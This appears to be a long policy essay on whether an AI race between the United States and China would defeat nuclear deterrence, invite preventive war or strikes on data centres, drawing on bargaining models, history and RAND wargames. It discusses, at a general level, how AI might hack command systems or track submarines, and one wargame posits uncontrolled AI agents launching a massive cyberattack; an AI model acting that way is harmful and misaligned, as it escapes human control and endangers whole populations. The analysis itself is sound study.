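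In Abraham and colleagues' model of the race, resilience would make an agreement on restraint easier to maintain if it made coming second less harmful, but harder if, like safety research, it mainly reduced the damage all sides would suffer, because the prospect of that damage discourages cheating.

Supporters of resilience and supporters of an agreement are most likely to clash over secrecy. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, whereas proposals for mutual restraint assume that each side can find the other's large data centres. Inspectors could still count the chips inside a building with thick walls, air defences and spare generators, but if a country hid the building, its rival could no longer check whether it was keeping to the agreement.

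## Would superintelligence overcome a nuclear-armed rival?

The four views first disagree about what a lead in AI could do to a country with nuclear weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the leader to have "complete dominance", and his case for racing is much weaker if he is wrong. MAIM depends on China fearing domination enough to sabotage American projects. If nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, China has less reason to attack those projects and the United States has less reason to race.

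A state could dominate its rival by conquest, seizing its territory or replacing its government by force. It could also use threats to coerce the rival. Or the rival might keep its territory and government but gradually lose influence. Nuclear weapons protect a country well against conquest, but they may do little to prevent such a decline.

People who expect dominance suggest several ways a superintelligence could achieve it. It might hack the systems that control a rival's nuclear weapons, find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry them, or shoot down the missiles. It might produce swarms of autonomous weapons, or weapons nobody has yet imagined. Or it might make its owner so rich that other countries no longer matter.

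Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, whom James Fearon quotes in his 2025 chapter for Perry World House, list five hard problems that AGI could cause for national security:

- "wonder weapons" that suddenly give the first state to have them a large advantage
- a broader shift in the global balance of power
- non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems that threaten security on their own account
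- greater instability between states.

Fearon thinks wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a first strike. He worries more about non-experts with deadly weapons.

### Why North Korea is hard to invade

Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from present models to superintelligence. He starts from Thomas Schelling's point, made in the 1960s, that the destructive power of nuclear weapons mattered less than a state's ability to use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

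Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's, and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now the United States, despite having thousands more warheads, cannot safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that a richer economy and a better army, which AI might well provide, would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

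North Korea is an imperfect example because nuclear weapons are not its only protection. It could also devastate Seoul with conventional missiles, as Fearon notes, and it has a defence treaty with China. The Kim family had already stayed in power for over fifty years after the Korean War when the country first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Still, the American failure to disarm North Korea is good evidence that a huge material advantage does not guarantee obedience.

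### Threats and responses

Fearon imagines an exchange with someone who believes AGI could defeat any nuclear deterrent.

| What AGI might do | Fearon's response |
|---|---|
| Hack the nuclear command system | Disconnect the system thoroughly from outside networks |
| Brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, or the country's leaders | He has no answer, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems |
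| Build a perfect missile defence | This may be physically impossible, and a state could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country instead, perhaps along drug routes |
| Detect every smuggled bomb | "That would really be something" |

He compares this kind of debate to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, no defence is good enough, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research immediately, by force if necessary. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with them.

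### Hacking the command system

In March 2025 Mitre warned a Senate committee about a "splendid first cyber strike", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Strategists call a first strike "splendid" if it leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. But in Mitre's example the victim loses only its ability to retaliate with cyberattacks, so it would still have its missiles. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, goes further, raising the possibility that a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

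To disarm a nuclear power, hackers would have to reach the weapons or the systems that carry the launch order. Fearon points out that communications can be repaired, so an attacker who disabled them would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the repairs were finished. Even an isolated command system has to send orders to submarines by radio, and he suggests protecting these orders with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. Even a superintelligence cannot calculate a truly random code that its owner uses only once, though a spy could photograph it.

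The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. Stuxnet got past one but did only partial damage, which would not be enough against a nuclear arsenal. Cutting communications between a government and its nuclear forces might also fail to prevent retaliation. Sealed letters from the prime minister tell the commanders of British missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

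The people who run a nuclear arsenal are probably its weakest point. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or officials to act against their core interests, but spies have often betrayed their countries for money. Disabling a whole arsenal this way would be much harder than stealing its secrets, because the AI would have to corrupt many people at once without any of them reporting it. Fearon thinks this would take something close to mind control.

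### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to find even the quietest submarines. Several nuclear specialists share a milder version of this worry. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) quotes Rose Gottemoeller's warning that sensors everywhere, combined with AI, may expose submarines and mobile missiles.

Lin was reviewing Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which argues that submarines and missile launchers can stay hidden. To find them, a computer has to combine data from radar, sonar, satellites and spies, a task called sensor fusion. Geist sees two obstacles. The data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information, and collecting more data does not help an analyst work out which data to ignore. The computing required also grows faster than the amount of data, so an exact answer may come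 too late to use in a war.

Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical trucks, then photographs ten again an hour later. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in the two pictures. A computer can find the best match quickly without trying them all. For three or more pictures, no known fast method always finds the best match, though programs often find a good one.

Complexity is a weaker barrier than it first seems. Lin accepts Geist's argument but adds that it applies to the hardest cases, while many real battlefields may be easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues more generally that a small advantage in intelligence can bring large returns even when problems get rapidly harder, and *10 quick takes about AGI* says that complexity theory sets no practical limit on what AI can do. But *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016)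 points out that for some problems even a good approximation is out of reach.

Geist has a good reply in this case, because the hider can make the problem harder on purpose. A state that fears discovery can deploy decoys, jam sensors and change its routines. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does, so it can test its tricks in advance, and AI would help it do so. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, thought that misdirection was already winning against attempts to see the whole battlefield. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible to track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface in the first quarter of the new century, but it did not become possible in that time.

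An approximate answer is also less useful for a disarming strike than for most military tasks. Suppose a state has 100 hidden weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all, and one weapon survives on average. At 99.9%, the chance of complete success rises to 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing a city or more. But the chances might not be independent. If one flaw let the attacker track every launcher, the attacker might destroy them all, so a state is safer with several kinds of weapon that don't share a weakness.

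Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned the first time, so even a superintelligence could not give its owner a reliable estimate of the chance of success. He also passes on a colleague's suggestion that if submarines ever became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't hunt them.

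### Stopping missiles in flight

Aschenbrenner's evidence for missile defence is the Iranian attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. At that rate, three would get through, and they could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads.

He expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That would help if interceptors missed at random, but much less if they all missed for the same reason, such as being fooled by a decoy. Fearon also lists ways to avoid a defence: hypersonic missiles and warheads in partial orbit can change course unpredictably, and a state could release undersea drones near an enemy's ports.

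Countermeasures take time, however. Fearon cites Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia developed partly in response to American missile defences. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited those defences, but Vladimir Putin did not reveal Poseidon until 2018. Russia was not in a hurry, because its existing missiles could already overwhelm the American system. But a state facing an intelligence explosion might have only months. It could disperse its weapons quickly or prepare to launch them at the first warning, though preparing to launch on warning would make an accidental war more likely.

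### Swarms and stronger armies

Aschenbrenner suggests that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a rival's territory, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases with smuggled drones shows that a limited version is possible. But Fearon cites the same attack as evidence for his own side, because it shows how a weaker state could get weapons past a stronger one's defences. The attack also left Russia's submarines and missiles untouched. A mouse-sized drone can't carry enough energy to follow a submarine across an ocean.

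Weisiger doubts that better or faster decisions would bring an easy victory in a conventional war. Armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes guess wrong. When Germany defeated France in 1940, it deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but it might have lost its army if they had reacted sooner. Even the best plan an AGI could have found would have been a gamble. New weapons also lead to new defences, such as the jammers and nets that both sides use against drones in Ukraine. An AI-run army would lose equipment constantly, so its factories' output would limit how much it could achieve.

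Fearon expects AI to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground and better targeting makes that deadlier. But he thinks one side might win conventional battles quickly if it could find every flaw in its own networks while disabling the other's communications. He doesn't know whether this is realistic, and even then the loser would still have its nuclear weapons.

### Can anything bind a superintelligence?

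The hardest route to assess is an unknown kind of weapon, such as Aschenbrenner's idea of a way to switch off all of a rival's nuclear weapons remotely. Zweibelson (2026), in *The Future of War and the Arrival of Techno-Eschatology*, expects AI to exceed human ability within about a decade and says that existing military thinking cannot contain it. Nobody can test a claim about an unknown weapon, so Fearon instead identifies four kinds of limit on what any intelligence could do.

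**Physics** limits what an AI can do. For example, it can't send signals faster than light. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds limits on how fast a computer can work, how little energy it can use and how much information fits into a given space.

If a general chooses between two lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result until the order goes out. An AI could in theory predict the toss from exact measurements, but it wouldn't have them.

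An AI can't say whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because the situation is too complex and too much information is missing. It might offer probabilities, but there is no track record of nuclear strikes to check them against.

Even if an AI designs a brilliant drone swarm, people with conflicting interests and private information still have to work together to build factories, agree on budgets, train soldiers and make thousands of small decisions. Fearon cites Arrow's theorem that no method can turn individual preferences into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few mild fairness conditions.

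Geist and Alvin Moon (2025) take a similar approach in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. According to Fearon's chapter, they look for fundamental limits on AGI in physics and computational complexity.

The main objection is that an AI could win without breaking these limits. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a very intelligent system is unlikely to break a hard limit, but might well undermine the assumptions of people who rely on it. The German military trusted its Enigma machine because it had far too many settings for anyone to try them all. Allied codebreakers got around this by exploiting operators' mistakes, captured documents and a flaw in the machine's design. Similarly, an AI doesn't have to predict the general's coin if it can bug the room or prepare for both attacks, and it doesn't have to find a submarine in the open ocean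 if it can tamper with the vessel in port.

The limit on coordination is the easiest to question, because fewer people would have to agree if robots ran the factories and the army. Arrow's theorem also matters little to a dictator, who doesn't need to respect everyone's preferences. But people would have to build the first robot factories, so the limit would still apply at the start, when a short lead matters most.

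Fearon's limits therefore rule out an AI that knows everything, but not one that defeats every defence its opponents happen to have. His stronger point is that an attacker would find it hard to be certain of success, because it needs to get almost everything right on the first attempt against an enemy who is trying to surprise it. The objection shows that success is possible, but a leader would need much more than that before risking several cities.

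Governments could gather evidence on this now. A navy could give its best AI all its sensor data and see whether the AI can track the navy's own submarines for months. Officials could let a frontier model attack a copy of the nuclear command system, and test missile defences against large salvos with realistic decoys. Repeated success in all three tests would seriously weaken Fearon's case against conquest. Failure would be less conclusive, since it would apply only to that model and those sensors. The results would probably stay secret.

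### Coercion without conquest

A state that can't safely invade a rival might still be able to threaten it. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on how badly each side wants the prize as on the strength of its army.

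Suppose two nuclear powers dispute an island worth 100 to the challenger and 300 to the defender, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The challenger should accept up to a 10% risk of nuclear war to get the island, and the defender up to 30% to keep it. The defender can therefore raise the risk beyond what the challenger should accept, and giving the challenger a better army would not change either limit.

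If AI gave the challenger a missile defence that cut its own losses from 1,000 to 250, the challenger could accept a risk of up to 40% and would win the auction, even though a quarter of the damage would still get through. So AI might give a state more power to coerce a nuclear rival long before it made conquest possible.

The invented numbers rest on the assumption that a quarter of the damage is a quarter as bad. If losing five cities is nearly as unacceptable to a leader as losing fifty, a partial defence is much less useful. The defender could also build more weapons. Geist takes a middle position in *Deterrence under uncertainty*, arguing that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

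Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory that matters less to its rival, or territory from a country without nuclear weapons. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, though the United States could do more to protect those forces. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and AI-backed coercion is most plausible against them.

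There is some historical evidence about coercion between nuclear powers, and most of it favours Fearon. For example, American superiority has not made North Korea disarm. The best new evidence would come from crises in which a nuclear state faced a rival with much better AI over something vital to both. If the weaker state repeatedly gave way despite caring at least as much about the outcome, that would count against him. Smaller disputes would be weaker evidence, because states often concede things they don't much value.

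### Falling behind without a fight

The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in 1991, but they did not stop it from losing its allies in Eastern Europe or from breaking up. Its economy had fallen behind and its republics wanted to leave, and nuclear threats could not solve either problem.

AI might do something similar to a rival by making the leader's economy grow much faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this idea and calls its conclusions tentative. Today a larger economy doesn't automatically grow faster. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which raises output further. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets larger.

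In Forethought's simplest formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose country A starts with an output of 60 and country B with 40, and at first they grow at 6% and 4% a year. After ten years A has 150 and B has 67. After fifteen years A has 600 and B has 100, so A's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%. During the seventeenth year A's output becomes infinite under the formula, so the formula can describe only a limited period.

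One objection to this argument is that countries trade, so the rest of the world could form a bloc larger than the leader. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks an AI boom could raise that share to around 70%, judging by Britain's rise in the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have over half. But no country can make everything it needs, and leaving world trade might cut everyone's output to a third for a while.

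Forethought takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, and a German firm might use it to run factories and build better robots in Germany. To stop this, the United States would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

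In a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that spying and copying happen at human speed. If the leader progressed 100 times faster than normal, its rivals would not copy it 100 times faster. This is a fair point if rivals have only human engineers, but a country with good AI of its own could copy faster too.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) studies when a lead grows and when it fades. It models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use, companies learn from that use, and the profits pay for more hardware. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, copying and slow investment sometimes closed the gap, but sometimes even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance.

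In the model, an intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance, but wide use of AI and reinvestment could also produce it without one. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that a company like DeepSeek can close the gap in AI models without closing the gap in infrastructure. The economic model assumes that AI works reliably and can fully replace human labour, and both assumptions probably make dominance look more likely than it is.

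Growth may also be less dramatic. Forethought admits that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. In a RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045, AI agents could raise annual economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. A country that held this advantage over its rival for twenty years would roughly double its economy relative to the rival's. This would change the balance of power considerably, but the rival would still matter.

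Very large differences in wealth could eventually weaken Fearon's argument about conquest. A country with 99% of world output could afford far more sensors and interceptors than its rival could afford decoys. However, North Korea's deterrent still works even though the American economy is already roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, although the United States has never devoted anything close to its whole economy to defeating it.

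A country could also lose influence if a rival used AI to manipulate its politics. Fearon doubts that an AI could get large majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects more distrust and division, which would make it harder for a government to act. Nuclear weapons don't protect against this, and AI might divide the leading country's own society as much as its rival's.

Evidence about influence is easier to gather than evidence about conquest, because much of it is public. Sytsma suggests watching how quickly each country spreads AI through its economy, how much it invests in hardware and how much its systems improve through use. A gap that kept widening even as the follower copied the leader's models would support the case for lasting economic dominance. In his simulations the follower's countermeasures work best while the gap is small, so a government that waits for clear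 proof may no longer be able to do much about the gap.

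## Would a state that expects to fall behind attack first?

A state that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently weaker could use force to stop this, which would be a preventive attack rather than a pre-emptive one. MAIM depends on states being willing to attack for this reason, and Aschenbrenner worries that the losing side in a race would attack the winner's projects before it was too late.

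### A promise the stronger state would break

In Fearon's bargaining model, two states of fixed strength should usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. When power is shifting, states can fail to find one even if they agree about who would win, because of a commitment problem. The rising state can offer generous terms today, but it can't credibly promise to stay generous once it is stronger.

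Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 now and 300 later, because AI will make it more valuable. B has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but once A has a superintelligence, B's chance will fall to 0.1. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner keeps the prize for good.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190. If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole of today's prize, worth 100. Later, war will be worth only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 to B, so A will have no reason to offer it more than 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to B, which is 70 less than war, and A has nothing more to give today to make up the difference.

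A also expects 190 from fighting now, so both sides would gain if A gave B all of today's prize and 100 of the later one, leaving each with 200. But when it came time to share the later prize, A would get 200 by keeping its promise and 280 by breaking it. B foresees this and attacks, even though neither side has lied or made a mistake.

### What would make peace possible

The result depends on the numbers, and fairly modest changes to some of them are enough to allow a deal.

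| What changes in the example | What B expects from fighting now | The most B can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 190 | 120 |
| B's later chance of winning is 0.4 instead of 0.1 | 190 | 210 |
| War costs B 120 instead of 10 | 80 | 100 |
| B can rely on getting 100 of the later prize | 190 | 200 |
| B sees only a 40% chance that A's AI will work | 190 | 192 |
| The prize doesn't grow, and is worth 100 later | 90 | 100 |

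Making war more damaging to B deters it only if the damage is large. If the damage rose from 10 to 30, fighting now would be worth 170 to B. But B's threat to fight later would become worthless, so the most it could get from peace would fall to 100, and fighting now would still be better by 70. Peace becomes the better choice only if war does at least 100 of damage to B, a quarter of everything at stake. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, which is the main reason to doubt that China or the United States would start a war over AI.

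A's promise becomes believable if A would lose more than the 80 it would gain by breaking it. Other states might punish A, or B might keep some way of hurting it. An American promise about AI would be especially hard to believe, because private companies make many of the key decisions. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker in his analysis of sabotage, partly because he expects the government to take a more active role if China attacks. Before an attack, though, Chinese leaders would have to believe that Washington meant its promise and could control its companies.

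A could also share some of its AI. If this raised B's later chance of winning to 0.4, B would accept 80 today and A would still end up with 210, more than it would get from war. A government that wanted a decisive strategic advantage would refuse, because sharing works by giving that advantage up.

The political scientist Robert Powell, who developed Fearon's argument in 2006, found that bargaining breaks down when power shifts both far and fast. Suppose the later prize arrives in three instalments of 100, and B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.37, then 0.23, then 0.1. A can keep the peace one step at a time by giving B 89, then 65, then 36 and then nothing. That adds up to 190, as much as B would expect from war, and A can add a little more. B ends up as weak as in the first example, but it never loses so much at once that A can't compensate it. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence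 will come in many steps, this is a reason for optimism. An intelligence explosion would be much closer to the first example.

The last row of the table complicates Drexler's argument that abundance will leave rivals with less to fight about. Today's concessions are enough to keep B from attacking when the prize doesn't grow, but not when it grows as it does here, because most of the wealth will arrive after A has become strong enough to take it. Drexler could reply that B might be content with a small share of an enormous total, but B would then have to trust A to leave it that share.

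### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider the political consequences of continued rapid progress towards AGI. They identify variables that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war, and apply them to three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to fighting. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to go to war to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

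The second finding is surprising, because most of the debate is about the state that fears falling behind. One possible reason is that the leader can have more to lose by waiting. Suppose A in the example already has its superintelligence and a 0.9 chance of winning, but expects B to catch up and make the odds even. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 400 − 10 = 350 to A, while peace is worth at most 100 + 140 = 240. A would give up at least 110 by keeping the peace, compared with 70 for B in the original example. A state with a monopoly also has better weapons and less to fear from its opponent's.

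If the United States gained a long lead over China and that lead began to shrink, American leaders would face the same temptation to attack first, perhaps with more power to act on it. This should worry people who want such a lead, since they usually argue that it would let America be careful.

Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is compatible with Delaney's higher one. If we multiply the probabilities Delaney gives for his first two premises, we get a 42% chance that China both expects to lose nearly all its power and sabotages American AI badly enough to delay it by six months. But he counts covert sabotage and cyberattacks, which may never lead to war, so sabotage could be quite likely even if war is not.

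Beliefs matter as much as the technology. In the example, B should fight if it thinks there is more than about a 42% chance that A's AI will shift the odds, whether or not it actually would. In his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark sums up the answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they convince leaders that AI will change the world, they may also convince them that it is worth attacking a rival to stop it. If they say little, they have to hope that powerful AI will somehow make the world more stable when it arrives.

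Saying little about superintelligence is hardly an option now that the American president talks about it in public and AI companies advertise it. An unprepared government might also be more dangerous than an informed one, because it would have only a few days to decide what an apparent breakthrough meant. Advisers can at least be clear about what they don't know. A leader who hears that AGI might bring military dominance should also hear that dominance might take years to achieve, and that a follower might copy the AGI within months. If B expects to catch up soon, it has much less reason to fight.

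A state may also not know when to attack. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, sees the main danger in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when a state may fear a breakthrough that it can't confirm.

### What past governments did

Governments have faced similar choices before, mostly over nuclear weapons.

| Attacker, or would-be attacker, and target | What it feared | What it did | What followed |
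|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | An oil embargo and the growth of the American navy | Attacked Pearl Harbor | Japan lost the war |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–1954 | A Soviet nuclear arsenal | Rejected preventive war | The Cold War, without a direct war |
| United States and China, 1963–1964 | The first Chinese bomb | Considered an attack and decided against it | China tested its bomb in October 1964 |
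| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | China's small nuclear force, during border fighting | Hinted at an attack but held back | The two sides began talks |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | A nuclear reactor near Baghdad | Bombed it | Iraq expanded a secret weapons programme |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | Suspected chemical, biological and nuclear programmes | Invaded | Inspectors found no active programmes |
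| Israel and Syria, 2007 | A secret nuclear reactor | Bombed it | Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, June 2025 | Iran's nuclear programme | Bombed its nuclear sites | A larger war began in February 2026 |

All the attacks from 1981 onwards hit states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In all three cases where a nuclear power considered attacking another great power's nuclear programme, it held back. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until 1949, but its army could have overrun much of Western Europe. This fits the example, in which peace is the better choice if war would do enough damage.

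The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 is also the closest precedent for the kind of war that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely. The United States did not fight to keep its monopoly, though some American officers wanted to. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if he received the order. President Truman rejected preventive war, and Eisenhower's administration later ruled it out in its national security policy.

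Kennedy's officials were worried enough about a Chinese bomb to sound out the Soviet Union about joint action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest, and in September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb the following month. Less than eight years later, Richard Nixon went to Beijing to seek help against the Soviet Union. A government considering preventive war has to predict its rival's intentions as well as its strength, and American officials in 1963 would not have foreseen this change in relations with China.

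Japan is the main counterexample. Its leaders knew that the United States could outproduce them, and they attacked because they expected the gap to widen. The American embargo had cut off most of their oil, so waiting would soon have left their ships without fuel. Chinese leaders who believed that American chip controls would shut them out of superintelligence might reason the same way. But chips are less urgent than oil, because China can make some of its own and its army can still move without them. Unlike China, Japan also faced no risk of nuclear retaliation.

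Eight cases are too few to give a probability, especially since a different selection might lead to a different conclusion. The danger from AI may also be greater than these cases suggest. A rival with a few atomic bombs could deter an attack but could not easily dominate its neighbours, whereas a government might expect a rival with a superintelligence to be able to dominate them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recognises that fear of subjugation has sometimes driven great powers to preventive war.

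The attacks on Iraq and Iran suggest that force may achieve less than the attacker hopes. Israel destroyed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then put far more people and money into enriching uranium in secret. Eight months after the strikes on Iran in June 2025, the dispute over its nuclear program was still unresolved. An attack on an AI project might likewise lead the targeted state to build a better-protected one.

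### Rehearsing the decision

RAND has used its "Day After AGI" exercises to test how Americans might reason in such a crisis. In the Two Moonshots scenario, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

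The exercises share a format described in RAND's report on a related scenario. Ten to sixteen people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, play for two hours without preparation. In most versions they act as the president's senior national security officials, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players discuss options that their fictional staffs have drawn up and recommend one to the president.

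RAND ran the Two Moonshots game six times. Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules to help American companies, and some wanted to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how hard to push against China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. The main findings do not include an armed attack, though players did discuss options that could make the US–China relationship less stable in a crisis.

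The players who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. This gives some support to the claim that beliefs about AGI drive the risk of conflict. The players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last. That seems the right thing to assess, since a temporary advantage would rarely be worth a war.

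In Robot Insurgency, a game RAND ran four times, the United States suffers a huge cyberattack and at first can't tell who is responsible. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. A real government might have retaliated against China by then. If it already expected China to sabotage its AI industry, it would be even more likely to blame China by mistake.

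Rich Girven of RAND describes the exercises as a way to practise for crises before they happen. They are useful for that, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is. Even with sixteen players each time, Two Moonshots would have involved fewer than a hundred people, none of whom faced the consequences of their decisions. The staff papers also limited which options the players considered. Most importantly, everyone played the American side, so the exercises offer no evidence about whether a Chinese government that expected to fall behind would attack first. RAND plans to look for trends once it has run each scenario often enough.

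### Data centres as targets

Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 shows that a state will hit such buildings in wartime. Accounts differ on whether one of the three sites, in Bahrain, was struck. Amazon said a drone landed near it, in a statement reported in *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (Fortune, 2026), but *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) counts it as struck.

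The attack also caused outages at banks, payment systems, and ride-sharing and food delivery services. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can switch to another zone if one fails, but Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the attack took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline at once. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the attack the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size.

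Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting the US armed forces, according to torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military uses Amazon's cloud to run the unclassified version of Claude, but the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. TechRadar claimed that they had knocked American war-fighting systems offline, but the public evidence doesn't establish this.

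Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes the strikes on data centres as part of Iran's retaliation for the American and Israeli attack of February, alongside strikes on military bases and other civilian infrastructure. Iran was not trying to keep a rival from building a powerful AI, and the sites it hit served ordinary customers. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about whether a state at peace would start a war to destroy data centres.

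Instead of the all-out war in the example, B could launch a limited strike on A's AI project. If the strike destroyed the project and kept the odds even, B's later bargaining position would be worth 140 instead of 20, a gain of 120. If the strike had only a 50% chance of working, the expected gain would be 60, and B should not attack if it expected to lose more than that from A's retaliation. B would also lose whatever A might have conceded to avoid the attack. A strike that only delayed the project would be worth even less.

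Some Americans have considered making such a strike themselves. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Its nine main recommendations include rehearsing the decision to act against a Chinese AGI project, including when and how, and preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Bombing is not among them, so TechRadar's headline about the report, "Bomb Chinese data centers", makes it sound more warlike than it is. The report also recommends talks with China about AI.

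Stokes's own analysis gives the United States less reason to strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and would sometimes fail. He also thinks AGI might not arrive at a single visible moment, in which case American leaders could bomb too early, on a false alarm, or too late to matter. Stealing the technology would be safer than bombing and would do more to close the gap.

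Chinese commentators took the report as a threat. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* compared its talk of strikes to terrorism and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also emphasised that CNAS has long advised the US government, so its ideas might become official policy. The article is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because the newspaper has its own reasons to make American strategists look reckless. But a Chinese official who also read the report as a threat would want to hide and scatter the country's data centres. American analysts would then find it harder to tell how close China was to AGI, and a false alarm would become more likely.

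## Would AI systems on opposing sides escalate?

In the crises described so far, people decide whether to attack. If both sides delegate part of that decision to AI systems, the outcome will also depend on how the two systems respond to each other.

AI can play three roles in a crisis. It can advise the people who decide, as Maven and Claude did in the war on Iran. It can act by itself within limits that people set in advance, like an air-defence system that may shoot down incoming missiles without human approval but may not fire across the border. Or it can decide how far to take the conflict. Armed forces already use AI or simpler automation in the first two roles. The third is still hypothetical for nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use them, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*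 (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

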